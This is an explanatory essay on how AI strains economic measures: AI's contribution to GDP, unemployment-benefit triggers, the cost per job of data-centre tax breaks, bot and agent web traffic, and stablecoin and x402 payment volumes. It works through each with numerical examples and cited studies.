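The estimates for 2025 are $110 billion for training, $164 billion for services, $12 billion for electricity and $11 billion for labour. Subtracting electricity and labour from the total for training and services leaves about $250 billion, six times as much as in 2023 and roughly the revenue of American passenger airlines.

Ordinary value added includes wages, and adding them back gives about $262 billion, of which labour receives only 4.3%. The true share is probably higher. Korinek and McKelvey simply assumed that labour in AI services costs a tenth of the computing, and the rest of the $262 billion partly covers the cost of chips that other people made. But even several times this share would be far below the share workers receive in the economy as a whole.

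The $250 billion is in current prices. Measuring the growth in real output requires deciding how much better the product has become. Korinek and McKelvey tracked the lowest price of AI text at each of several levels of test performance and found that it fell by about 97% a year. Newer models also give longer answers, so the effective price fell by about 94%, and a dollar bought about 16 times as much each year. Spending on the computing behind these answers grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the quantity grew about 39-fold. Using similar adjustments for training, they find that real AI GDP grew by about 2,600% a year in both 2024 and 2025.

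If these improvements had passed fully into final goods and services, they would have raised American real GDP by two percentage points in 2024 and four in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey call this an upper bound and acknowledge that nobody knows how closely test scores follow economic value. The Conversable Economist blog adds that, beyond some point, users may value extra speed and power less and less. For example, someone who uses AI to tidy up emails gains little from a model that can also prove theorems.

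### The bookkeeper and the bakery

The economist Diane Coyle has raised the more basic objection that AI is mostly an intermediate input, something companies use to make other things. GDP includes such inputs only through the price of the final product, because counting them separately would count them twice.

Suppose a bakery sells $200,000 of bread a year and pays a bookkeeper $50,000. It replaces the bookkeeper with an AI service for $10,000 and sells the same bread at the same price. GDP does not change. Wages fall by $50,000, the AI company's income rises by $10,000 and the bakery's profit rises by $40,000. If the service becomes 16 times better the following year, GDP still does not change unless the bakery makes more or better bread.

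Korinek and McKelvey accept that standard accounts treat most AI output this way, and they offer AI GDP as an addition to those accounts, mainly because of what AI might do in the future. Better computer chips used to raise output by helping people do more, so the number of people and the hours in their day limited the effect. Software that replaces people might not face that limit. A finance ministry that looked only at AI companies' current revenue could be badly unprepared for a fall in wage tax revenue.

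AI that households use directly is a final product, but many households pay nothing for it. A free chatbot that helps somebody contest a parking fine adds nothing to measures based on revenue, so GDP understates what people gain from it.

### More goods and slower growth

Surveys could in principle put a value on free services. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, argues that real GDP would still have a deeper problem. Growth in real consumption, the main part of real GDP, is an average of the growth of individual goods, weighted by how much people spend on them:

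g = Σ σᵢgᵢ,

where gᵢ is the growth in the quantity of good i and σᵢ is its share of spending. In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents string quartets, whose number grows by 1% a year. Once people spend half their money on each, measured growth is 3%. As they get more food than they can enjoy, they spend more of their money on music, and growth approaches 1%. They have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and they have music as well, yet measured growth is slower.

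This could not happen if everyone had the same tastes and divided their spending in the same proportions at every income. Real consumption would then be a consistent measure of how well off people were. But rich people spend a smaller share of their money on food than poor people do.

Trammell accepts that life is usually better in countries with a higher GDP, because in any given year they can afford more of the goods that exist. But this does not show that a future with faster growth will be better than one with slower growth. If robots could make everything, including more robots, growth might become extremely fast. It might also stay modest while people's lives changed radically, because spending kept moving to new things that were still scarce. Trammell gives roughly even odds that growth will never exceed about ten times its present rate.

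The argument is theoretical, and Trammell chose the examples to make the effect large. But it means slow growth would be weak evidence that AI was doing little for people, much as Ireland's fast growth was weak evidence that Irish people were doing well. Correcting GDP for new goods would also not show how the bakery's bookkeeper was doing, because the formula does not depend on who does the spending.

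### "Ghost GDP"

In February 2026, James van Geelen's firm Citrini Research and the entrepreneur Alap Shah published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", an essay written as a memo from June 2028. Its preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", but it went viral and alarmed investors. The essay uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that adds to the national accounts but never circulates through the economy people live in.

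*'Ghost GDP,' a white-collar recession, and the death of friction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a scenario in which companies replace office workers with AI and the workers cut their spending. Other companies then sell less, so they protect their profits by replacing more workers. AI does not make up for the lost customers because "machines spend zero dollars on discretionary goods". By 2028 in the scenario, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, share prices have fallen by 38%, and formerly well-paid workers are struggling with their mortgages.

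Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, objects that every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to somebody. If a server hall does the work of 10,000 people, its owner receives the revenue and either spends it or saves it, which can fund investment. In a report covered by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, the trading firm Citadel Securities similarly argues that companies will reinvest their profits, distribute them or pay them in tax. Both also argue that cheaper production lowers prices, which lets people buy more with the same income.

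GDP can stay the same while workers consume much less, if other spending rises enough. Suppose an economy has an output of 100, in which workers earn 56 and spend 95% of it, while owners earn 44 and spend 40%. (These spending rates are invented.) Consumption is 70.8. If 10 units of income move from workers to owners, consumption falls to 65.3, and GDP stays at 100 only if other spending rises by 5.5, perhaps because companies build new data centres. Workers would then be consuming 18% less with no change in GDP. If other spending doesn't rise by that much, companies sell less and GDP falls.

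So the essay's name for the problem, "ghost GDP", is misleading, because a collapse in spending would be visible in GDP. In *Modeling ghost GDP*, a working paper that borrows the phrase, GDP falls by 1.0% in the mildest scenario and by 11.5% in the worst, with unemployment at 20%. An official watching GDP would be more likely to miss the case without a recession, in which output holds up and its owners receive more of it.

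Something like this may have happened before. Friedrich Engels observed that British output per person rose in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries while wages stagnated, and the economist Robert Allen named the period "Engels' pause". Lichtenberg reports that Allen thinks the United States and Britain have been in another pause since the early 1970s.

### Labour's share and household spending

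The latest American figures fit the slow version better than the crash. According to *Modeling ghost GDP*, labour's share of output outside farming fell to 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. At that level, each further percentage point lost reduces total pay by about 1.8% if output stays the same. But the paper puts unemployment at 4.4%, less than half the rate in the Citrini scenario.

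The low share is poor evidence of what AI has done. If Allen is right, wages began to lag behind output half a century before companies had AI that could do office work. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* argues that if AI is not yet raising productivity much, it cannot be reducing demand for labour much either. The share also counts all salaries together, so it would not show a shift in pay from office staff to a few highly paid AI engineers.

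Household spending does not show a clear break either. It grew at an annual rate of only 0.5% in the first quarter of 2026, when GDP grew by 2.1%, which looks like the pattern Citrini described. But Yardeni QuickTakes' *Booming AI Imports Depressing US GDP, Though Not Final Sales* reported a projected rebound to 2.0% in the second quarter, and Zacks put GDP growth that quarter at 1.5%. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend.

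Household spending is also less closely tied to wages than the scenario assumes. *Modeling ghost GDP* gives 158.4 million employees and an average wage of $67,920, or about $10.8 trillion a year in total wages before tax. Consumer spending is about $21.4 trillion. Income from sources such as pensions, government benefits, self-employment and investments funds much of the difference.

Some household spending already depends on AI. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that if household wealth stopped growing in 2026, for example because share prices fell by about 7% in the second half of the year, consumption growth would be about one percentage point lower. Share prices depend partly on the profits investors expect from AI, so some households are already benefiting from profits that companies have not yet earned. A family that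 owns no shares gets none of this benefit. If that family lost its wages and cut its spending by $30,000 while shareholders spent $30,000 more, total consumption would be unchanged.

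## Employment as a measure of need and benefit

GDP did not change when the bakery replaced its bookkeeper with software, but the number of people with jobs fell by one. Governments therefore often look at employment to see how people are doing. They treat job losses as a sign that people need help, for instance when they extend unemployment benefits. They also treat new jobs as a sign that the public will benefit, as when they give a company a tax break for building in their state.

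### What people lose with a job

In 1931 the social psychologist Marie Jahoda and other researchers began to study Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill had closed. About three-quarters of the families had nobody in work. The researchers asked villagers to record how they spent their days, watched how fast they walked down the main street, and counted library loans. Unemployed men walked slowly, stopped often and could barely account for their time. Library loans fell by about half in two years, although the library had stopped charging and people had far more time to read. The women's days were fuller because they still had households to run.

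Jahoda later argued that, besides providing income, a job divides up the day, brings people into contact with others outside their family, gives them status and involves them in a common purpose. An official who knew that somebody had a job could therefore guess that they had all of these. But researchers cannot tell from Marienthal how much each of them mattered, because the families there lost most of their income at the same time.

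Later evidence suggests that the effect of leaving work depends on the person. Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson’s article*, cites research showing that job loss significantly increases mortality, and expects governments to find it easier to replace lost income than lost purpose. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, reports that lower-income workers feel more purpose in life after they retire. The two findings are compatible because people who retire have usually planned to stop working and have a pension, while people who are dismissed often have no such plan or pension. Stevenson also describes Japanese survey data in which a sense of purpose depended much more on volunteering and community life than on income.

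### When states extend unemployment benefits

Most American states pay regular unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. A federal-state programme called Extended Benefits adds more weeks when unemployment in a state is high, on the reasonable assumption that people then need longer to find work. The programme allocates these weeks using thresholds, or "triggers", based on two different unemployment rates.

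The familiar *total unemployment rate* comes from a household survey. It is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is everyone who has a job or is unemployed. To count as unemployed, a person without a job must be available for work and, with few exceptions, must have looked for it in the past four weeks. The *insured unemployment rate* comes from benefit claims. The Hawaii Department of Labor defines it as the number of people eligible for regular benefits divided by the number of workers the insurance covers.

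Every state must use the first trigger below. The others are optional, and the National Employment Law Project's *Background Paper on The Federal Extended Benefits* (2015) found that all but 12 states had adopted the second.

| Rate | Threshold | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured | 5% over 13 weeks | At least 120% of the average for the same weeks of the previous two years | 13 |
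| Insured | 6% over 13 weeks | None | 13 |
| Total | 6.5% over three months | At least 110% of the rate in either of the previous two years | 13 |
| Total | 8% over three months | At least 110% of the rate in either of the previous two years | 20 |

Whether people receive extended benefits can depend on which unemployment rate is used. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020* (2020), Arizona's extended benefits ended on 12 December 2020, when the state's total unemployment rate was 7.4%, or 161% of the previous year's rate. That would have satisfied the third trigger, but Arizona's insured rate was 4.16%. Alaska's total rate was lower, at 7.0%, but its extended benefits continued with an insured rate of 6.57%.

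The gap exists partly because the insured rate leaves out people who have used up their regular benefits, the people the programme exists to help. As they run out of benefits, the rate falls, even if none of them has found a job. An older study, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers*, found that triggers based on total unemployment gave extended benefits to substantially more of these people.

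The comparison with earlier years also suits recessions, in which unemployment jumps, but not a gradual loss of jobs to machines. If a state's total unemployment rate rose from 6.2% to 6.4% and then to 6.7% over two years, it would pass the 6.5% threshold, but the state would not qualify under the third trigger because the rate would be only 8% above its level two years earlier.

### Fifteen people without work

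Suppose a labour force has 100 people, five of whom are unemployed, so the unemployment rate is 5%. Ten more people then lose their jobs, which leaves 15 without work. The new rate depends on how many of the ten keep looking for work. The last column assumes that the state has adopted both triggers based on total unemployment and that the rate was 5% a year earlier.

| Of the ten who lose their jobs | Unemployed | Labour force | Unemployment rate | Extra weeks of benefits |
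|---|---|---|---|---|
| All keep looking | 15 | 100 | 15.0% | 20 |
| Eight stop looking | 7 | 92 | 7.6% | 13 |
| All stop looking | 5 | 90 | 5.6% | 0 |

In the middle row, the eight people who stop looking are not counted in either the top or the bottom of the fraction. They would usually get no benefits anyway, because states require claimants to search for work. But their decision shortens extended benefits from 20 weeks to 13 for the seven who are still looking.

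People whom companies never hire are even harder to notice. Suppose nobody loses a job, but ten workers retire and their employers buy software instead of hiring ten school-leavers. If the school-leavers look for work, the survey counts them as unemployed and the total rate rises to 15%, but the insured rate hardly changes because people who have never worked generally cannot claim benefits. If the school-leavers give up looking or stay in education, the total rate is only 5.6%. Either way, the number of people with jobs falls from 95 to 85, as it did when companies dismissed people.

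An obvious fix is to track the share of all adults who have a job, which does not depend on whether anyone is looking for one. If the 100 people live in a place with 125 adults, this share falls from 76% to 68% in every row of the table. The Economic Policy Institute's *Proposed tiers of extended benefits and economic benchmarks* would end first-tier benefits only after unemployment had fallen far enough and the share of prime-age adults with jobs had risen by 0.2 percentage points in three months. A state could then no longer end these benefits merely because people had stopped looking for work. However, "prime-age" normally means 25 to 54, so the measure would leave out most people looking for their first job.

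### Young workers and AI

That gap matters because some of the clearest signs of AI's effect on jobs concern people under 26. In the 2025 paper *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, America's largest payroll company. They compared occupations in which AI can do much of the work, such as software development and customer service, with occupations in which it can do little. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, after they accounted for changes that affected a whole company. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew.

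The timing fits the spread of AI chatbots, but technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates. Comparing workers within the same company removes some of these influences, but companies may still have cut junior posts in exposed occupations for some other reason.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, also from 2025, reported a quite different result for Denmark. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who had adopted AI chatbots did no better or worse in pay or hours than the others, and the data ruled out average effects larger than about 1%.

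The studies disagree partly because they observed different people. The Danish study mainly followed people who already had jobs, so it could find no effect on them even if companies were hiring fewer beginners. Denmark may also differ from the United States. Both studies cover the period before companies had today's more capable AI systems, so they are better evidence of where job losses may start than of how far those losses have gone by the end of 2026.

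Marinescu thinks AI is unlikely to automate most jobs in the medium run, because it cannot yet do physical work cheaply. People may instead move from office work to physical work, often after a long period of unemployment and for lower pay. If so, employment could recover while many people remained worse off.

### Poor in work, well off without it

A low unemployment rate can therefore hide a good deal of need. In the American survey, anyone who does one hour of paid work in a week counts as employed. If the ten people in the example all found delivery work, unemployment would return to 5% and the share of adults with jobs would return to 76%, even if the new work paid only a quarter of their former wages.

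The opposite error is also possible. Suppose that 40 of the original 95 workers happily stop working because they receive enough income from automated companies. The labour force shrinks to 60, of whom the same five are unemployed, so the unemployment rate rises from 5% to 8.3%. That is high enough to trigger 20 extra weeks of benefits, although nobody has lost a job against their will. The share of adults with jobs would be even more misleading, since it would fall from 76% to 44%.

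Income data would correct both errors about money, but they would not show whether people had company or something to do. Stevenson notes that in the past, women kept out of paid work often found meaning in relationships and community life, so a society without jobs need not resemble Marienthal. Marinescu is more cautious and warns that people could be worse off if social norms do not adapt, or if nothing encourages them to pursue worthwhile activities the way wages now encourage them to work.

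### Tax breaks for data centres

States that compete for companies treat jobs as a benefit in themselves. Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, lets qualifying data centres buy servers and related equipment without paying sales tax. According to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia*, a December 2024 review by the state legislature's auditors, a company must normally invest $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. In economically distressed areas, $75 million and ten jobs are enough.

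Data centres need few people once they are running. According to JLARC, a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, or one per 5,000 square feet, while some distribution centres have one per 650 square feet. About 1,500 people work on the site at the height of construction, but a building takes only 12 to 18 months to complete.

The minimum number of jobs does not rise with the size of the tax break. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) implies that companies save about $59 million for each $1 billion of exempt equipment. A company with $1 billion of equipment and 50 workers at a site would therefore save about $1.2 million per job. If it installed $3 billion of more powerful servers instead, it would save about $3.5 million per job and still meet the same job minimum.

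In Virginia, the companies' tax savings rose by 50% between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, while their workforce grew by only 18%, so the savings per job rose from about $162,000 to $207,000. The companies reported these figures themselves, and the state did not check them.

Dividing the tax relief by the number of permanent jobs gives high costs elsewhere too:

| State and period | Tax relief | Permanent jobs | Relief per job |
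|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, fiscal year 2025 | $1.94 billion | 9,395 | $207,000 |
| Georgia, fiscal year 2025 | $474 million | 1,641 | $289,000 |
| Washington, urban counties, 2023–26 | $42.4 million | 53 | $800,000 |

The figures for Georgia come from the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), and those for Washington come from the Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026). The states' figures are not strictly comparable because Virginia counts every job at the companies, Washington counts only the jobs they added, and Georgia counts only the jobs it attributes to the exemption.

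Georgia's auditors give a far lower cost of $42,646 per job, because they subtract the $41.5 million of tax that the state gets back and divide by all jobs, including 8,505 in construction. Construction workers do benefit, and JLARC found that many in Virginia move straight on to the next data centre. But this continues only if the state keeps attracting new projects, whereas the permanent jobs last as long as the building operates.

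### Data centres that would have come anyway

It is harder to tell whether the exemption created the jobs at all. The University of Georgia researchers who did the analysis estimated that 70% of the state's data centres would have come without it. The auditors initially left out this share and reported 28,350 construction jobs and 5,471 permanent ones, according to GPB (2026), a Georgia broadcaster. The publicly corrected figures are exactly 30% of these.

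Virginia's tax department makes nearly the opposite assumption, based on JLARC's earlier work, that 90% of the investment would have gone elsewhere. Let b be the share that the exemption attracted, C the total tax relief and J the number of jobs. The state loses nothing by exempting a company that would otherwise have stayed away, because it would never have collected the tax. Leaving aside any other taxes the companies pay, the real loss for each additional job is therefore

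(1 − b)C / bJ.

| Share attracted by the exemption | Additional jobs in Virginia, 2025 | Tax lost per additional job |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8,456 | $23,000 |
| 30% | 2,819 | $482,000 |

The same payrolls and tax records thus give cost estimates that differ by a factor of 21. Counting the jobs more carefully would not resolve the difference, because nobody can observe where the companies would have built without the exemption. The companies also have an interest in saying that it was decisive.

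Supporters can also point out that the data centre exemption compared well with other subsidies. JLARC estimated in 2024 that $1 million of relief added 84 jobs across Virginia's economy, while the average state incentive added 58. Cardinal News (2026) used JLARC's estimates to rank the exemption second among Virginia's incentives, with about $6.10 of labour income for each dollar of relief. But JLARC's November 2026 review found only 29 jobs per $1 million, according to *Data center sales tax break cost state $4 billion over 5 years* (Scott, 2026).

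### Local taxes

Job counts also leave out tax revenue, which may be the main local benefit of data centres. Counties tax the servers and buildings even when the state exempts the purchase from sales tax, so a site with expensive equipment and few workers can bring in a great deal of money. In Loudoun County, where Virginia's industry is concentrated, data centres supplied 31% of local tax revenue in the 2023 fiscal year. Loudoun and neighbouring Prince William County used the money to lower property tax rates and build up reserves, and Mecklenburg County used it to build schools.

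For a county, a data centre's small workforce is an advantage, though a subsidy rule based on jobs counts it as a weakness. Local officials told JLARC that data centres put less demand on roads and schools than industries that employ more people.

The size of this benefit depends mostly on local tax rates. JLARC calculated that Virginia counties would collect between $0.4 million and $10.8 million over five years from a data centre with $150 million of computer equipment. One county could therefore collect 27 times as much tax on the equipment as another, even if their data centres were identical and employed the same number of people.

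Most of the gains also go to local governments, while the state bears most of the cost. JLARC's November review estimated that the exemption returned 22 cents in state tax for every dollar companies saved, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). That estimate leaves out local taxes, but the Virginia Department of Taxation includes them and projects $5.3 billion of revenue over five years against $3.2 billion of relief, with about two-thirds of the revenue going to local governments. The department's revenue projection is probably too high, because it treats all existing jobs as saved by the exemption in each of the two years it studied. Adding the years together may count some workers' taxes twice.

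### Changes in 2026

Several states have cut these subsidies, largely because their cost has grown so quickly. Ohio expected to lose $136 million in 2025 but lost close to $1.6 billion, according to TechRadar. Its governor has paused the exemption for new applicants only. Arizona's budget freezes its exemption through 2029 (Priest, 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*).

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) counted bills to repeal or restrict these subsidies in at least 25 states. Eight states passed such bills, and only Maine repealed all of its subsidies. Maine's law applies to data centres that begin operating on or after 1 August 2026, according to Thomson Reuters.

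Washington State has ended its urban tax exemption for refurbished data centres, the only projects that had used it. State auditors recommend letting the rest expire. The governor also wants to end the last exemption for new data centres, which would raise more than $25 million a year but needs the legislature's approval, according to Robinson (2026), in *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*.

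Lawmakers have also considered changes short of repeal. An Iowa proposal would have required the state to report how much revenue the subsidies cost, and a New York proposal would have capped the subsidy for each project. Unlike a minimum of 50 jobs, a cap limits what the public pays no matter how much equipment a company installs.

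## Online users and payments when software acts

Companies use counts of web traffic and payments to estimate how many people they serve. A page view usually meant somebody was reading, an account meant a user, and a payment meant somebody had bought something. Software now produces all three in large numbers, sometimes for an identifiable person and sometimes for nobody.

### What a page view pays for

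Websites cannot see their readers, but a web server logs every request it receives, so counting page views costs almost nothing. These counts came to determine how much a site earned. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, describe the old bargain: publishers let search engines copy their pages, search engines sent readers back, and publishers made money from those readers. (All three write for Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than 20% of the web and sells tools for blocking crawlers, the programs that copy web pages.)

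Much of that money came from advertising, partly because fixed card fees made payments of less than a dollar uneconomic. Visa recounts that in 1997 engineers reserved a web status code, "402 Payment Required", for a future in which people would pay for individual pages.

Other decisions rely on similar counts. Site operators buy server capacity to match the requests they expect, and investors compare young companies by their active users or transactions. A city might decide whether to renew an online advice service based on how many residents appear to use it.

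What a site should count depends on the decision the count will inform. Suppose an AI agent (software that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps) looks through ten online shops and buys a pair of shoes for someone. All ten shops need enough server capacity to handle its requests, and the shop that sells the shoes gains a customer. But an advertiser who paid for a banner on those pages gains nothing, because no person saw the ad.

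### Wikipedia's missing readers

Wikipedia needs human visitors, even though it does not sell advertising, because some become editors or donors. NDTV reports a concern that fewer visits will mean fewer editors and donors. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, therefore tries to separate human page views from automated ones.

Around May 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation noticed unusually heavy traffic that looked human and came mostly from Brazil. It updated its bot detection, applied the new rules to all traffic from March to August, and found that much of the extra traffic in May and June came from bots built to evade detection. Human visits had seemed to be holding up despite competition from AI, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. After the revision, they were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024.

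A modest number of views from disguised bots can make a decline in human traffic look like growth. Suppose a site had 100 million views in one month, all from people. A year later, it has 92 million views from people and 15 million from bots that it mistakes for people. It will report growth of 7%, although human views have fallen by 8%.

The foundation's figure is also an estimate. A sudden rise from one country prompted the foundation to investigate, but a slow rise spread over many countries might have gone unnoticed. If undetected bots remain in the 2025 data, the true fall is larger than 8%. But the foundation applied the new rules only to 2025, so if similar bots had inflated the 2024 figures, the true fall is smaller.

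The foundation thinks people increasingly get information through AI search and social platforms, according to Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise*. In the first section's model, machine activity M rose while activity per person q fell. Someone who reads an AI-written answer based on a Wikipedia article still benefits from the article, but doesn't see the edit button or the request for donations. An 8% drop in views therefore need not mean that Wikipedia informs 8% fewer people.

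Bots affect how much server capacity a site needs. The Pew Research Center reports that bots viewed Wikipedia pages more than 88 billion times in 2025. Human views have averaged about 508 million a day over the past decade, or 185 billion a year, so if 2025 was close to that average, bots accounted for roughly a third of all views. A Wikimedia Foundation presentation attributes 35% of its page views to bots, but 65% of its most expensive traffic.

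The difference arises because the foundation caches popular pages, so it can answer most human requests cheaply. Crawlers also visit obscure pages, so more of their requests go through to the main data centre, which is more expensive. Per page view, bots cause about three and a half times as much of this expensive traffic as people do. An engineer who planned capacity from human views alone would buy too few servers.

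### Bots, agents and people in web traffic

Software now makes more web requests than people do. IBM's *The web’s top user?* reports that Cloudflare's public tracker showed bots making 57.6% of HTTP requests in June 2026. An HTTP request is a message that asks a server for something, and loading a single page can take dozens. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* reports that 53% of web traffic was automated in 2025, up from 51% the year before.

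The human share of web traffic can fall even when people use the web more. According to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, the security company HUMAN found that automated traffic grew by more than 23% in 2025, while human traffic grew by about 3%. If the two had started out equal, the human share would have fallen from 50% to about 46%. But Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic to some of the most heavily crawled categories of site fell by as much as 40% in less than a year.

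The companies that measure traffic divide it up in different ways:

| Company | Main division | How it treats AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | People and bots | Separates AI bots, Google's crawler and other bots in requests for web pages |
| Imperva | People, good bots and bad bots | Adds AI agents as a third kind of automated traffic |
| HUMAN | People and automated traffic | Divides AI traffic into training crawlers, scrapers and agents |

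None of these divisions cleanly separates software working for a waiting person from other software. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* counts three kinds of crawler as AI bots: training crawlers, which collect text for building models; search crawlers, which compile an index; and "user action" crawlers, which fetch a page because somebody has just asked a chatbot for something. The last kind is delegated activity, and Cloudflare found that it grew more than 15-fold in 2025. But AI bots other than Google's made only 4.2% of requests for web pages that year, and Google's crawler made another 4.5%. If about half of all traffic was automated, as Imperva found, most of it came from older kinds of bot.

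Weiss and colleagues classified 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 as collecting training data, up from 22% in spring 2025. More than 36% came from crawlers that combine training with search or agent use, so a site's operator cannot tell from such a request whether anyone is waiting for the answer.

HUMAN classifies software that clicks links and fills in forms as agents. Fortune (2026) reports that this traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, or about 80-fold. But it still made up only 1.7% of AI traffic in 2025, compared with 67.5% for training crawlers. Imperva classifies automated traffic partly by intent, which creates a different difficulty. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* explains that legitimate and malicious automation are hard to tell apart when both use the same channels and follow the same steps.

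### The owners behind Moltbook's agents

Counting accounts instead of requests keeps one visitor from being counted thousands of times for making thousands of requests, but one person can also open thousands of accounts. Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, went viral at the end of January 2026 and soon advertised 1.5 million registered agents. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that outsiders could access the site's database, which listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. Within days the site's own count passed 1.6 million, according to Fortune (2026).

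Moltbook did not limit how quickly anyone could register agents, so one person could have created millions with a few lines of code. The average of 88 agents per owner is therefore a poor guide to how many a typical owner had. If one enthusiast had registered a million agents, the other owners would have averaged about 29 each.

The agents may not even have been AI. A person could post as an agent by sending a simple command, and Moltbook had no way to check. Wiz concluded that the network consisted largely of people operating fleets of bots. People posing as machines would therefore have misled anyone trying to count the AI systems talking to each other, which is the reverse of Wikipedia's problem.

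Other figures also suggest that registrations overstated activity. The database contained 4,060 private conversations between agents, or about one for every 370 registered accounts, although most agents may have preferred to post in public. One of the most popular agents had 502,223 reputation points and 18 followers. The number of owners, 17,000, is a much better guide to how many people took part, but it is still a count of accounts. One person could have opened several, or signed up once and never returned.

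### From $62 trillion to about $450 billion

Money can move without anyone making a payment, so transfer records are not necessarily better evidence of people than accounts are. The difference between transfers and payments can be large for stablecoins, which are digital tokens whose issuers aim to keep them worth a fixed amount of an ordinary currency, usually one dollar. Stablecoins move on blockchains, public ledgers that record the amount, time and addresses of every transfer but not its purpose.

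In *Stablecoin Payments* (2026), Batra, Zevin and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimated how much of this money was used to pay for something in 2025. They used data from the blockchain analysis company Allium.

| | 2025 value |
|---|---|
| All transfers | $62 trillion |
| Minus bots, likely bots and internal transactions | $50 trillion |
| Minus intermediate steps | $7.5 trillion |
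| Adjusted volume | $4.2 trillion |
| Minus transfers within, to and from exchanges | $1.2 trillion |
| Minus investment and trading | $1.5 trillion |
| Minus transfers of unclear purpose | $0.95 trillion |
| Payments for goods and services | $0.35–0.55 trillion |

(The figures are rounded and do not add up exactly.)

The team removed obvious anomalies to reach the $62 trillion total, such as $300 trillion of tokens that the company Paxos created by mistake. The next rule excludes known bots and any wallet that makes at least 1,000 transactions or moves at least $10 million within 30 days, on the assumption that software probably controls such wallets.

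Another rule counts only the largest transfer within each transaction. Suppose someone exchanges $100 of one stablecoin for another, and the exchange software moves the money in three steps of $100. The raw data show $300 of transfers, while the rule counts $100.

The team then inferred the purpose of the remaining transfers from how each wallet behaved. Regular one-way transfers to a separate party look like payments, while money that arrives and quickly leaves again looks like trading. Batra and colleagues did not count doubtful cases as payments, and they could not see payments that companies settle on their own books, so they regard their estimate of payments as a lower bound.

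The number of transactions shrinks too, though by less. BCG counted almost 16 billion stablecoin transactions in 2025. Just under two billion remained after the first adjustments, and about 650 million were payments. Payments made up about 4% of transactions but less than 1% of the money.

McKinsey's *Stablecoins in payments* reaches a similar estimate of about $390 billion, or 0.02% of payments worldwide, from a raw total of up to $35 trillion. The agreement is reassuring because the two raw totals differ by a factor of almost two. But McKinsey attributes roughly 60% of the money to businesses paying each other, compared with about 40% in the BCG study. The two methods are also not entirely independent. Visa agreed the filters for its own stablecoin dashboard with both Allium and Artemis, which supplied McKinsey's data, and the dashboard uses nearly the same limits of 1,000 transactions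 and $10 million.

Filtered totals can still be misleading. Rolfe reports in *The Stablecoin Volume Illusion* that Visa's dashboard recently reduced 30 days of transfers from $4.6 trillion to $1.1 trillion. The "adjusted" total still includes trading, and it is more than twice McKinsey's estimate of payments for a whole year.

The activity limits can also exclude real people's payments. An unidentified wallet that pays 1,200 employees once a month exceeds 1,000 transactions, so the filter discards all 1,200 wages. A trading bot that stops at 900 transactions passes the filter unless it moves too much money. When Visa introduced the dashboard in 2024, it classed most transfers as "inorganic", and its filters reduced the volume on 30 April 2024 from more than $75 billion to just over $8 billion. Stablecoin experts told DL News that the label was not necessarily right.

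### What AI agents buy

Newer payment systems are designed for software from the start. The most widely used is x402, which is built on the long-unused HTTP status code 402. It lets a program buy something, such as a search result, without anyone having to approve the purchase. The program sends a request to a server, which replies with a price. The program then sends a signed payment, an intermediary called a facilitator records it on a blockchain, and the server delivers the result.

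Estimates of how much agents spend this way vary greatly. Levine's *The honest number behind AI agent payments* compares three figures for the same 30 days. News reports gave $24 million, blockchain data showed about $3 million, and $1.6 million remained after an analyst removed wash trades, in which someone sends money in a circle to make a market look busy.

Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) examined 18.3 million payments from August 2026 on five blockchains. About 88% of the money went through a single contract that moves stablecoins between blockchains. Its users sign their transfers in the same format as x402 payments, but they are not buying anything from an agent's supplier. Without that contract, the total falls from $2.59 billion to $317 million.

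Agents seem to account for 71% of payments by number, but Bitquery traced 83% of the agent payments it found to two repetitive patterns. In one, a wallet had paid the same address about three times a second for 52 days. In the other, a few hundred addresses sent 5.7 million one-cent payments, worth about $57,000 in total, to a few dozen others. Excluding both patterns leaves roughly 2.2 million agent payments a month. These payments look automatic, but a blockchain doesn't record whether an AI model decided to make them.

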